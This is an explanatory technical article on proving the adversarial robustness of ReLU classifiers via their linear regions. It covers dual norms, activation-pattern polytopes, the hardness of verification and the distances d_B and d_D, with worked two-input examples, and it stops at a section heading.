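# Certified robustness of ReLU networks from their linear regions, and its cost in accuracy

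## What is a robustness certificate, and why is a ReLU network linear on polytopes?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input smaller than a stated size can alter the class a neural network predicts for it. Researchers want such proofs because small changes to an input, called adversarial perturbations, can make a classifier switch to a wrong answer. In an image, the change is often too slight for a person to see, and the network's confidence in the wrong answer can still be high. Researchers have proposed many defences, but *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) notes that later attacks got past many of them. Later attacks cannot defeat a certificate within the stated size, because the proof covers every perturbation up to that size, including those that no attack has found.

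A ReLU network is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0,t)$, so each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of which units do which, the network is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant). The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, and the distance from a point to the polytope's flat walls has an exact formula that can be used to compute certificates. But ordinary training leaves the polytopes very small, and training that enlarges them can reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

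### The size of a perturbation

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ into $K$ scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to $x$. Work on robustness mostly measures it in one of these norms:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

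A radius means little without its norm. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at once, whereas an $l_1$ limit of 0.1 applies to the sum of the absolute changes across all pixels. The $l_\infty$ ball (all inputs within a given $l_\infty$ distance of $x$) contains the $l_2$ and $l_1$ balls of the same radius, so a guarantee at $l_\infty$ radius 0.1 is much stronger than one at $l_1$ radius 0.1.

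If the network predicts class $c$ at $x$, the minimal perturbation is the solution of

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{s \neq c} f_s(x+\delta) \geq f_c(x+\delta).$$

This minimum is the length of the shortest step from $x$ to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal. Croce and colleagues also require $x+\delta$ to be a valid input, such as an image whose pixels stay in $[0,1]$. Dropping that requirement cannot increase the minimum, so a lower bound proved without it still holds with it.

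An attack searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the class. If it finds one, the size of that $\delta$ is an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. A certificate gives a lower bound, the certified radius $r$. If the two bounds are equal, the size of the minimal perturbation is known exactly. A failed attack does not prove that an input is robust, because the attack may have been weak, and a verifier may also fail to certify an input that is robust.

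Every certificate in this subject needs the distance from a point to a hyperplane, and this is where dual norms come in. Let $g(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + b$ be an affine function. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes $g$ by $\langle w, \delta\rangle$, and Hölder's inequality limits that change:

$$|\langle w,\delta\rangle| \leq \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $l_2$ norm is its own dual, and $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ are dual to each other. Under an $l_\infty$ bound of $r$, an attacker can move every coordinate by $r$ in the harmful direction, which changes $g$ by $r\sum_i|w_i| = r\|w\|_1$. Under an $l_1$ bound of $r$, the absolute changes can sum to at most $r$, so the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest $|w_i|$, which changes $g$ by $r\|w\|_\infty$. Some $\delta$ always attains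 equality in Hölder's inequality, so the $l_p$ distance from $x$ to the hyperplane $g = 0$ is exactly $|g(x)| / \|w\|_q$.

### Clean, robust and certified error

A certificate covers a single input, but people compare networks by their error over a test set. Clean error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network misclassifies. Robust error, at a chosen norm and radius, also counts inputs that the network classifies correctly but would misclassify under some perturbation within the radius. Robust error usually cannot be computed exactly, so papers report bounds on it. Attacks give a lower bound. Certified error, the share of test inputs that the verifier fails to prove are classified correctly and robustly, gives an upper bound.

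Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 1,000 test images, an attack flips another 80, and a verifier proves 700 correct and robust. Clean error is 2%, robust error is between 10% and 30%, and certified error is the upper bound, 30%. The remaining 200 images are undecided. Better attacks would flip some of them, raising the lower bound, and better verifiers would prove some of them robust, lowering the upper bound.

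The undecided share can be very large. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs generated by an attack, often gives good resistance to attacks, but Croce and colleagues report that the upper bounds on robust error for models trained this way alone are often vacuous. Such a model may be robust without any proof that it is. Much of the work on training for certification tries to close this gap between robustness and proof rather than to lower robust error itself.

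### From an activation pattern to a polytope

Let the network have $L$ hidden layers, where layer $l$ has $n_l$ units, a weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ and a bias vector $b^{(l)}$. The output layer, number $L+1$, has no ReLU. The pre-activation of a unit is the input to its ReLU, and the unit is on if that input is positive and off if it is negative. The activation pattern at $x$ is the on/off state of every hidden unit.

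Now fix the pattern at $x$, assuming that no pre-activation there is exactly zero (almost every input qualifies). Write $\Sigma^{(l)}$ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Applying the ReLUs of layer $l$ at $x$ is then the same as multiplying by $\Sigma^{(l)}$, and the layers compose into affine functions of the input. Start from $V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$ and $a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$ and continue with

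$$V^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}V^{(l)}, \qquad a^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}a^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}.$$

At every input $z$ with the same activation pattern as $x$, the pre-activations of layer $l$ are $V^{(l)}z + a^{(l)}$, and the class scores are $V^{(L+1)}z + a^{(L+1)}$. Croce and colleagues point out that a forward pass can compute all of these matrices with little overhead beyond evaluating the network.

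Which inputs $z$ share the pattern? Unit $i$ of layer $l$ keeps its state as long as its pre-activation keeps its sign. With $s_i^{(l)} = \pm 1$ for the sign at $x$, the condition is

$$s_i^{(l)}\left(\langle V_i^{(l)}, z\rangle + a_i^{(l)}\right) \geq 0,$$

where $V_i^{(l)}$ is the $i$-th row of $V^{(l)}$. This is a half-space. There is one for each of the $N = n_1 + \dots + n_L$ hidden units, and their intersection $Q(x)$ is the linear region of $x$.

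The formula for a second-layer pre-activation is valid only where the first-layer units are in the same state as at $x$, and the first-layer inequalities guarantee this. If $z$ satisfies them, $V^{(2)}z + a^{(2)}$ is the second layer's pre-activation at $z$, so the second-layer inequalities apply to the actual pre-activations. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn. Where an inequality holds with equality, the unit outputs zero whether it is counted as on or off, so the affine formula also holds on the region's boundary.

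The region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, which are convex. It can be unbounded. Some authors reserve the word polytope for bounded sets, but here it covers both. The region can also have far fewer than $N$ walls, since many of the half-spaces may contain the intersection of the others. The same argument works for convolutions and residual connections as well as fully connected layers, and it extends to max-pooling and leaky ReLUs with some extra bookkeeping.

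### A network with two inputs

A very small network makes the geometry visible. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, with scores

$$f_1 = 3, \qquad f_2 = \max(0, x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2).$$

The hidden units have pre-activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they switch between active and inactive on the coordinate axes, and the linear regions are the four quadrants. On each quadrant the margin $f_1 - f_2$ is affine. The network predicts class 1 where the margin is positive.

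| Quadrant | Units that are on | $f_1 - f_2$ | Decision boundary in the quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \geq 0,\ x_2 \geq 0$ | both | $3 - x_1 - 2x_2$ | segment from $(3, 0)$ to $(0, 1.5)$ |
| $x_1 \geq 0,\ x_2 \leq 0$ | first | $3 - x_1$ | vertical ray down from $(3, 0)$ |
| $x_1 \leq 0,\ x_2 \geq 0$ | second | $3 - 2x_2$ | horizontal ray to the left from $(0, 1.5)$ |
| $x_1 \leq 0,\ x_2 \leq 0$ | neither | $3$ | none |

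The decision boundary consists of a vertical ray, a line segment and a horizontal ray. The vertical ray extends down from $(3,0)$, the segment joins $(3,0)$ to $(0,1.5)$, and the horizontal ray extends left from $(0,1.5)$. Class 1 is the region below and to the left of the boundary, and class 2 is the region above and to the right.

The distance to the decision boundary depends on the norm. At $x = (1, 0.5)$ the margin is 1, and the nearest piece of the boundary is the sloping segment, whose weight vector is $(1, 2)$ up to sign. In $l_\infty$ the distance is $1/(1+2) = 1/3$, and raising both coordinates by $1/3$ reaches the boundary. In $l_2$ it is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. In $l_1$ it is $1/2$, reached by raising only $x_2$, which counts double in $f_2$.

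### How the regions fit together

Every input has an activation pattern, so the regions cover the space, and $N$ units allow at most $2^N$ patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) proved in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* that the full-dimensional regions form a polyhedral complex, which means that any two regions that touch do so along a common face of both. The squares of a chessboard meet this condition, but the bricks in an ordinary wall don't, because the end of one brick meets the middle of another.

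Their proof adds the hidden units one at a time. A first-layer unit switches on or off at a hyperplane that runs through the entire input space, and cutting a polytope with a hyperplane leaves two polytopes that share a face. A second-layer unit's pre-activation is affine only within each first-layer region, so it cuts each region along a different hyperplane. These cuts join up because the network is continuous. On a face between two first-layer regions, the two affine formulas for the new unit agree, so they vanish at the same points and the cuts on either side meet the face in the same place. Induction extends the argument to later layers.

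The region boundary of a unit in layer $l$ has normal vector $V_i^{(l)}$, which depends on the input only through the states of units in earlier layers. The boundary is therefore flat as long as none of those units switches. When one does switch, one entry of $\Sigma$ changes and the boundary may bend.

The two-input network has only one hidden layer, but its decision boundary shows the effect, because the margin $f_1 - f_2$ has the same form as the pre-activation of a unit one layer up. The boundary bends only where it crosses the axes, at $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. If we added a second hidden layer with the single unit $\max(0, f_1 - f_2)$, this bent line would become a region boundary. It would cut three of the quadrants in two and leave the fourth whole, because the pre-activation is the constant 3 there and the unit never switches. The network would then have seven regions, all convex,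 even though the area above and to the right of the bent line is not.

Jordan and colleagues add that, barring an exact coincidence in the weights, crossing a wall between two neighbouring regions flips exactly one hidden unit, which helps when moving from region to region. Within a region, the inputs that the network assigns to class $c$ satisfy $K-1$ further linear inequalities, so they also form a polytope. The full set of inputs with the same predicted class as $x$ is a union of polytopes and is usually not convex. The size of the minimal perturbation is the radius of the largest ball around $x$ that fits inside this set.

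### Exact verification is hard in the worst case

One could therefore find the minimal perturbation by solving a convex problem in every region. Large networks have far too many regions for this to be practical, and there is good reason to think that no method avoids the difficulty altogether. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. The search for an adversarial example in an $l_\infty$ ball has this form, with the output constraint $f_s \geq f_c$ for a rival class $s$. They argued that the problem is NP-complete. Problems in NP are those where a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete ones are the hardest of them, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every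 problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

The argument turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "this or this or this". The network's inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ (a variable $x$, or $1 - x$ for its negation), the expression $1 - \max(0, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The network sums these expressions over all clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. A fast method for deciding whether the network can reach that output would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

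Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force them to 0 or 1, but the component meant to do this also allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which two ReLUs can compute and which equals zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had also used the counterexample itself as the quickly checkable evidence, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, and linear programming can find a suitable input in that region or show that none exists, in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in choosing the region. *Verification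 of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that if the ReLUs are replaced by identity functions, a single linear program solves the problem.

Certification is the complementary problem of deciding whether *every* input in the ball keeps its class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classify this kind of universal check as coNP-complete. One pattern and one linear program are enough to show that a network is not robust, but if NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some true robustness claims have no comparably short proof.

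Approximating the answer is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the $l_1$ size of the minimal perturbation to within a factor of about $\ln n$ for networks with $n$ neurons. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer. The problem is easier when the input dimension is low. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that enumerating the regions takes time of order $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, up to a polynomial factor, for $d$ inputs and $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of at most $n$ units. This is manageable for the two-input example but not for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels. The paper also shows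 that, under a standard assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case.

All of these results concern the worst cases in families of networks that grow without limit. Under standard assumptions, they rule out a verifier that is both exact and fast on every ReLU network. They imply nothing about any particular trained network, which has finitely many regions and whose robustness at a given input may be easy to determine.

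Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, which in principle allows $2^{300}$ activation patterns. Their solver branches on a unit's state only when it must, and after it had branched on about 10% of the units, the resulting bounds often fixed the rest. For one safety property, it finished all 42 networks in about eight hours of total computing time, but other queries timed out. Running time also depended on the radius of the ball. At one test point, proving robustness took 6 seconds at $l_\infty$ radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1.

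The technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks whose weights and biases are chosen by an adversary and then perturbed by small random noise. It shows that no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time for all such networks, unless NP is contained in BPP (the problems that randomised algorithms solve efficiently). The difficulty therefore does not come only from rare coincidences among the weights, which the noise in trained weights might have removed. The networks have one hidden layer, and the inputs range over a unit box, which is an $l_\infty$ ball of radius $1/2$ around its midpoint, so the result applies directly to robustness certificates. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

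The difficulty of certifying a network on a given ball depends on how many hidden units can switch on or off inside the ball. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the ball is stable, and it acts there as an affine function. If only $k$ units are unstable, there are at most $2^k$ activation patterns to examine, however large the network. If $k = 0$, the ball lies inside a single linear region, so no search is needed.

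## How large a ball does one polytope guarantee?

If no hidden unit switches inside a ball, the network is a single affine function there, and its decision boundary within the ball consists of pieces of hyperplanes. The nearest point on a hyperplane has a simple formula. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) expresses this algebraically, noting that the nearest-point problem on one region of a ReLU network has a single critical point, whereas a polynomial network can have a curved boundary even on a single piece. For a ReLU network, it remains to find how far from $x$ the affine function holds.

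### The distance to a hyperplane

For $g(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + b$ with $w \neq 0$, the $l_p$ distance from $x$ to the hyperplane $g = 0$ is $|g(x)|/\|w\|_q$. Hölder's inequality, as in the previous section, rules out any shorter step. A step $\delta$ of exactly this length reaches the hyperplane in each norm:

- In $l_2$, move straight along the normal: $\delta = -g(x)\,w / \|w\|_2^2$.
- In $l_\infty$, move every coordinate by the same amount: $\delta_i = -g(x)\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) / \|w\|_1$.
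- In $l_1$, move only a coordinate $i$ with the largest $|w_i|$: $\delta_i = -g(x)/w_i$.

In each case $\langle w,\delta\rangle = -g(x)$, so $x + \delta$ lies on the hyperplane.

### The distances $d_B$ and $d_D$

Croce and colleagues apply the formula to two sets of hyperplanes. One set comes from the hidden units. On the region $Q(x)$, unit $i$ of layer $l$ has pre-activation $\langle V_i^{(l)}, z\rangle + a_i^{(l)}$, and the nearest of the hyperplanes where these vanish is at distance

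$$d_B(x) = \min_{l=1,\dots,L}\ \min_{i=1,\dots,n_l} \frac{\left|\langle V_i^{(l)}, x\rangle + a_i^{(l)}\right|}{\left\|V_i^{(l)}\right\|_q}.$$

The other set comes from the class scores. If the network predicts class $c$ at $x$, each rival class $s$ ties with $c$ on a hyperplane. On $Q(x)$ the margin $f_c - f_s$ has the weight vector $w_s = V_c^{(L+1)} - V_s^{(L+1)}$, so the nearest of these hyperplanes is at distance

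$$d_D(x) = \min_{s \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|w_s\|_q}.$$

A zero weight vector means that the quantity is constant on the region, so it has no hyperplane and drops out of the minimum.

The formula for $d_B$ runs over all $N$ hidden units, although many of their half-spaces are redundant and contribute no wall to $Q(x)$. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the standard test for redundancy, which relaxes one inequality slightly and solves a linear program to see whether the region then extends past the original hyperplane. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that testing thousands of inequalities one by one this way takes a very large amount of computation.

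Computing $d_B$ does not require this test, because the hyperplane of a redundant half-space is never closer to $x$ than the nearest wall, so including it cannot lower the minimum. Any straight path from $x$ to the far side of that hyperplane leaves $Q(x)$ through a wall no later than it crosses the hyperplane. For example, we could give the two-input network a third hidden unit with pre-activation $x_1 + 1$. This unit is on throughout the upper-right quadrant, so the line $x_1 = -1$ is not a wall there. The line is at distance 2 from $(1, 0.5)$, and the shortest path to it crosses the wall $x_1 = 0$ at distance 1.

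So $d_B(x)$ is exactly the distance from $x$ to the boundary of its region. It can be smaller than the distance over which the network stays affine, but this underestimate does not invalidate a certificate. If a unit has no effect on the scores near $x$, for instance because its outgoing weights are zero, switching it changes the activation pattern but not the affine function. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) therefore treats the margin of an input within its activation pattern as a lower bound on its margin within the complete linear piece.

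### The one-region theorem

Croce and colleagues' theorem covers two cases:

- If $d_B(x) \leq d_D(x)$, then $d_B(x)$ is a certified radius.
- If $d_D(x) \leq d_B(x)$, then $d_D(x)$ is exactly the size of the minimal perturbation.

For the proof, let $m_s$ be the affine function on the whole input space that equals $f_c - f_s$ on $Q(x)$. Take any input $z$ whose distance from $x$ is less than both $d_B(x)$ and $d_D(x)$. The bound $d_B(x)$ ensures that $z$ lies in $Q(x)$, so $f_c(z) - f_s(z) = m_s(z)$ for every rival $s$. Since $z$ is also closer than $d_D(x)$, it lies on the same side of every hyperplane $m_s = 0$ as $x$, so $m_s(z) > 0$. The network therefore predicts $c$ at $z$, so $\min(d_B(x), d_D(x))$ is a certified radius. This proves the case $d_B \leq d_D$.

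Now suppose $d_D(x) \leq d_B(x)$, and let $z^*$ be a closest point to $x$ on the nearest hyperplane $m_s = 0$. Its distance from $x$ is $d_D(x)$, so $z^*$ lies in $Q(x)$ or on its boundary. The affine formula holds in both places, so the network gives $c$ and $s$ equal scores at $z^*$. The minimal perturbation is therefore at most $d_D(x)$, and by the argument above it is no smaller, so it equals $d_D(x)$.

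If $d_D \leq d_B$, the nearest decision boundary lies inside the region, so the calculation gives the exact size of the minimal perturbation, which is NP-hard to find in general. If $d_B < d_D$, the calculation shows only that the class stays the same within distance $d_B$. The class need not change at the wall of the region, so the minimal perturbation can be much larger than $d_B$.

### Two points in the example network

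The two-input network from the previous section, with $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = \max(0,x_1) + 2\max(0,x_2)$, has inputs of both kinds. It predicts class 1 at $P = (1, 0.5)$ and $R = (2, -0.2)$.

| Input | Norm | $d_B$ | $d_D$ | Certified radius | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P = (1, 0.5)$ | $l_2$ | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| $R = (2, -0.2)$ | $l_2$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.626 |
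| $R = (2, -0.2)$ | $l_\infty$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.467 |

At $P$ the hidden units have pre-activations 1 and 0.5, and their weight vectors have length 1, so the walls are at distances 1 and 0.5. The sloping segment of the decision boundary is at $l_2$ distance $d_D = 1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$, as worked out in the previous section. This is less than 0.5, so it is the exact size of the minimal perturbation. The nearest tie is at $(1.2, 0.9)$, in the same quadrant as $P$.

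At $R$ the second unit is off, and the wall $x_2 = 0$ is only 0.2 away. The margin on this quadrant is $3 - x_1 = 1$, with a weight vector of length 1, so $d_D = 1$. Past the wall, however, the second unit switches on and adds to $f_2$. In the upper-right quadrant the boundary is the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$, whose distance from $R$ is $|2 - 0.4 - 3|/\sqrt5 \approx 0.626$. The closest point on the line, $(2.28, 0.36)$, lies in that quadrant, so 0.626 is the true distance.

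$d_D$ overstates the robustness at $R$, because perturbations well under 1 change the class. The value 0.2 is a correct guarantee but less than a third of the true distance. $d_D$ can also understate robustness. At $(3.5, 0.5)$, where the network predicts class 2, $d_D$ is about 0.671, but the nearest point of the real boundary is the corner $(3, 0)$, about 0.707 away.

Attacks use the formula for $d_D$ without computing $d_B$. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) linearises the network at the current point, uses this formula to find the rival class with the nearest hyperplane, moves towards that hyperplane, and linearises again. If the guess is wrong, the attack can correct it because it evaluates the network at the new point. A certificate needs $d_B$ because it must also cover points where the network is never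 evaluated.

In $l_\infty$, both $d_B$ and $d_D$ at $R$ stay the same, because all the relevant weight vectors point along an axis and have the same length in every norm. The true distance falls to $1.4/3 \approx 0.467$, since an $l_\infty$ attacker can raise both coordinates at once. Weight vectors in real networks have many non-zero entries, so the choice of norm affects $d_B$ as well. For $d$ inputs, $\|w\|_1$ lies between $\|w\|_2$ and $\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, so the $l_\infty$ distance to a hyperplane can be up to $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the $l_2$ distance, or up to 28 times smaller for a digit with 784 pixels.

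Whether the answer is exact can also depend on the norm. At $(1, 0.42)$, $d_B$ is 0.42 in both norms, but $d_D$ is about 0.519 in $l_2$ and 0.387 in $l_\infty$, so the theorem gives the exact minimal perturbation in $l_\infty$ and only a lower bound in $l_2$.

### Images have bounded pixels

The formulas above allow perturbations that push pixel values outside the valid range. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (0.9, 0.5)$, and the hyperplane is $z_1 + z_2 = 1.8$. The $l_\infty$ distance is $0.4/2 = 0.2$, but a step of that size ends at $(1.1, 0.7)$, and no pixel can exceed 1. Within the valid range, the brighter pixel can rise by only 0.1, so the other must rise by 0.3, and the distance becomes 0.3. If the hyperplane were $z_1 + z_2 = 2.1$, no valid image would lie on it.

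With the pixel limits included, the problem becomes

$$\min_z \|z - x\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w, z\rangle + b = 0, \quad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

This is convex but has no closed formula. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, reduced it to a search over one number. They did so by passing to the dual problem, which replaces the unknown image $z$ with a multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$ for the hyperplane constraint. In $l_2$, if $g(x) > 0$, each value of $\lambda$ determines a perturbation

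$$\delta_i(\lambda) = \min\bigl(1 - x_i,\ \max(-x_i,\ -\lambda w_i)\bigr).$$

Each pixel moves along the normal until it reaches 0 or 1 and then stays there. As $\lambda$ grows, $\langle w, \delta(\lambda)\rangle$ never increases, and the solution is the $\lambda$ at which it equals $-g(x)$. This inner product changes linearly between the values of $\lambda$ at which some pixel reaches its limit, so it is enough to sort these values and find the interval that contains the solution. Sorting takes most of the running time, which is of order $d \log d$.

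The other two norms have equally simple solutions. In $l_\infty$, the only unknown is the radius $t$, and every pixel moves by $t$ in the harmful direction or stops at its limit. In $l_1$, the attacker pushes the pixel with the largest $|w_i|$ to its limit, then the next largest, until the point reaches the hyperplane.

The theorem still holds after this change. Suppose a valid image $z$ is closer to $x$ than the part of any hidden unit's hyperplane that lies in the pixel range. If $z$ lay beyond one of these hyperplanes, the segment from $x$ to $z$ would cross it. The crossing point would be a valid image, because the pixel range is convex, and it would be closer to $x$ than $z$ is, which contradicts the assumption. So $z$ lies in $Q(x)$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If a hyperplane doesn't intersect the pixel range, its distance counts as infinite.

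Croce and colleagues also typically need to solve only a very small fraction of these problems. They first compute and sort the ordinary distances, which are never larger than the constrained ones. They then compute constrained distances in that order and stop once the smallest one found is below the next ordinary distance. They report that including the pixel limits raises their lower bounds by 20% on average, and that this can give an exact answer where they would otherwise have only a lower bound.

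### Other certificates from local linearity

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, use $\min(d_B, d_D)$ in the $l_2$ norm and call it the simplex certificate. If the closest adversarial example is inside the region, it lies on one of the affine decision hyperplanes and is at least $d_D$ away. If it is outside, the path to it crosses the region's boundary, so it is at least $d_B$ away. The smaller of $d_B$ and $d_D$ is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example. Their theorem does not include the case where this bound is exact.

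They also propose a decision boundary certificate, which does not use $d_B$ but works only for networks with one hidden layer. The point of the decision boundary closest to $x$ lies on the decision hyperplane of its region's affine function. One could therefore compute the distance from $x$ to the decision hyperplane of every activation pattern and take the smallest. At $R$ this gives the right answer, 0.626, which is the distance with both units on. The distance is 1 with only the first unit on and 1.7 with only the second, and there is no hyperplane with neither on.

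A network with 1,024 hidden units has up to $2^{1024}$ patterns, so Singla and Feizi relax the calculation. They replace the length of every pattern's weight vector with a common upper bound,

$$\left\|W_c^{(2)} - W_s^{(2)}\right\|_2\,\left\|W^{(1)}\right\|_2,$$

where the second factor is the largest singular value of the first-layer weights. They also let each unit's on/off indicator take any value between 0 and 1. The margin is linear in these indicators, so a convex solver can minimise its absolute value. At $R$ the smallest margin is 1 and the common bound is $\sqrt5$, so the certificate is 0.447. That is below the true 0.626 but more than twice the simplex certificate's 0.2.

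On a real network the ranking was reversed. Singla and Feizi trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five, and the simplex certificate was larger in every example. An earlier bound by Hein and Andriushchenko helps to explain this. It divides the actual margin at $x$ by the same product of norms, which limits how fast the margin can change anywhere in the input space. Singla and Feizi's numerator is a minimum over patterns that include the actual one, so it never exceeds the actual margin, and their decision boundary certificate never exceeds the older global bound. The global bound is itself weak. On networks with a smooth version of the ReLU, Hein and Andriushchenko obtained guarantees up to eight times larger by bounding the slope only near the input.

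Their local guarantee has a form that includes the one-region certificate. Choose a radius $r$ and find the largest value of $\|\nabla f_c - \nabla f_s\|_q$ in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The class cannot change within the smaller of $r$ and

$$\min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\max_{\|y - x\|_p \leq r} \|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_s(y)\|_q}.$$

The bound is stated for differentiable classifiers, but the argument also holds for ReLU networks because their slope along a line jumps only finitely often. With $r = d_B(x)$, the gradient is constant inside the ball and the guarantee is $\min(d_B, d_D)$. A larger $r$ lets the ball cross walls, but the bound must then allow for the steepest slope on the other side. At $R$, crossing the wall raises the slope from 1 to $\sqrt5$, but the guarantee still improves from 0.2 to 0.447.

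### What the calculation costs

For a network with one hidden layer, computing $d_B$ takes very little computation because $V^{(1)}$ equals $W^{(1)}$ at every input, so one can compute its row norms once and reuse them. Deeper layers require more work because $V^{(l)}$ depends on which earlier units are on. One forward pass is still enough, and Singla and Feizi point out that it avoids a separate gradient calculation for each unit. The pass carries a matrix with $d$ columns instead of the single vector used in ordinary evaluation, so the arithmetic in later fully connected layers grows by a factor of about $d$, although graphics processors handle such products well.

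Singla and Feizi report that their method takes 0.0037 seconds per input on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, while three methods that bound the network's outputs over a whole ball take 0.73 to 1.26 seconds. On a classifier of small colour photographs with seven such layers, their method takes 0.039 seconds and the others take 12.7 to 20.9 seconds. They took the competing times from earlier papers, so some unknown part of the gap comes from differences in implementation.

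The calculation can also be faster than an attack. On a traffic-sign network that Croce and colleagues had trained to have large regions, computing lower bounds and exact solutions took 1,701 seconds, while the strong and widely used Carlini-Wagner attack took 16,327 seconds. They had the exact minimal perturbation for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images, so they could also check the attack's results. On 2,330 images, the attack returned a perturbation at least 10% larger than the minimum, and in the worst case it was 235% larger.

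This faster method gives a looser bound whenever the nearest wall is closer than the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues compared the average certified $l_2$ radius from one region with that from a convex relaxation by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which bounds the outputs over a ball that may span many regions. On a digit network with one hidden layer, also trained for large regions, the average was 0.22 from one region and 0.69 from the relaxation. On a similar network for images of clothing, the averages were 0.30 and 0.50. On the traffic-sign network both were 0.69, as expected when nearly every image has $d_D \leq d_B$ and the one-region answer is therefore exact.

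## How small are the polytopes of ordinarily trained networks, and why?

Croce and colleagues trained the networks in these last comparisons to have large linear regions. On an ordinarily trained network, $d_B$ is usually tiny, and it limits the one-region certificate however far away the decision boundary is. This is in large part because $d_B$ is a minimum over all $N$ hidden units, so a single unit close to switching makes it small.

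### A minimum over many units

Suppose the distances from $x$ to the hyperplanes of the $N$ units were independent and uniform on $[0, 2]$, so that each hyperplane was 1 away on average. The smallest distance exceeds $t$ only if all $N$ distances do, which has probability $(1 - t/2)^N$. Its expected value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[d_B] = \int_0^2 \left(1 - \frac t2\right)^N dt = \frac{2}{N+1}.$$

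This is about 0.031 with 64 units and about 0.002 ($2/1025$) with 1,024 units. The average distance to a hyperplane is the same in both cases.

In the same model, a ball of radius 0.1 reaches any given hyperplane with probability 5%. With 1,024 units, about 51 can switch inside the ball on average, and the probability that none can is $0.95^{1024}$, or about $10^{-23}$. The one-region certificate therefore has essentially no chance of covering the ball, even though about 95% of the units are stable inside it.

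The model assumes that the distances are uniform and independent. Only the distances near zero matter for the minimum, and real distances need not be uniform there. If training left a gap around each input, so that the distances were uniform on $[0.2, 2]$, then $d_B$ would be at least 0.2 for any number of units. Real distances are also dependent. If the units came in groups of ten that shared a hyperplane, there would be a tenth as many separate distances, and the expected minimum would be about ten times larger. In deeper layers, the hyperplanes depend on $x$ and on which earlier units are on, which creates further dependence.

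### The number of regions and their size

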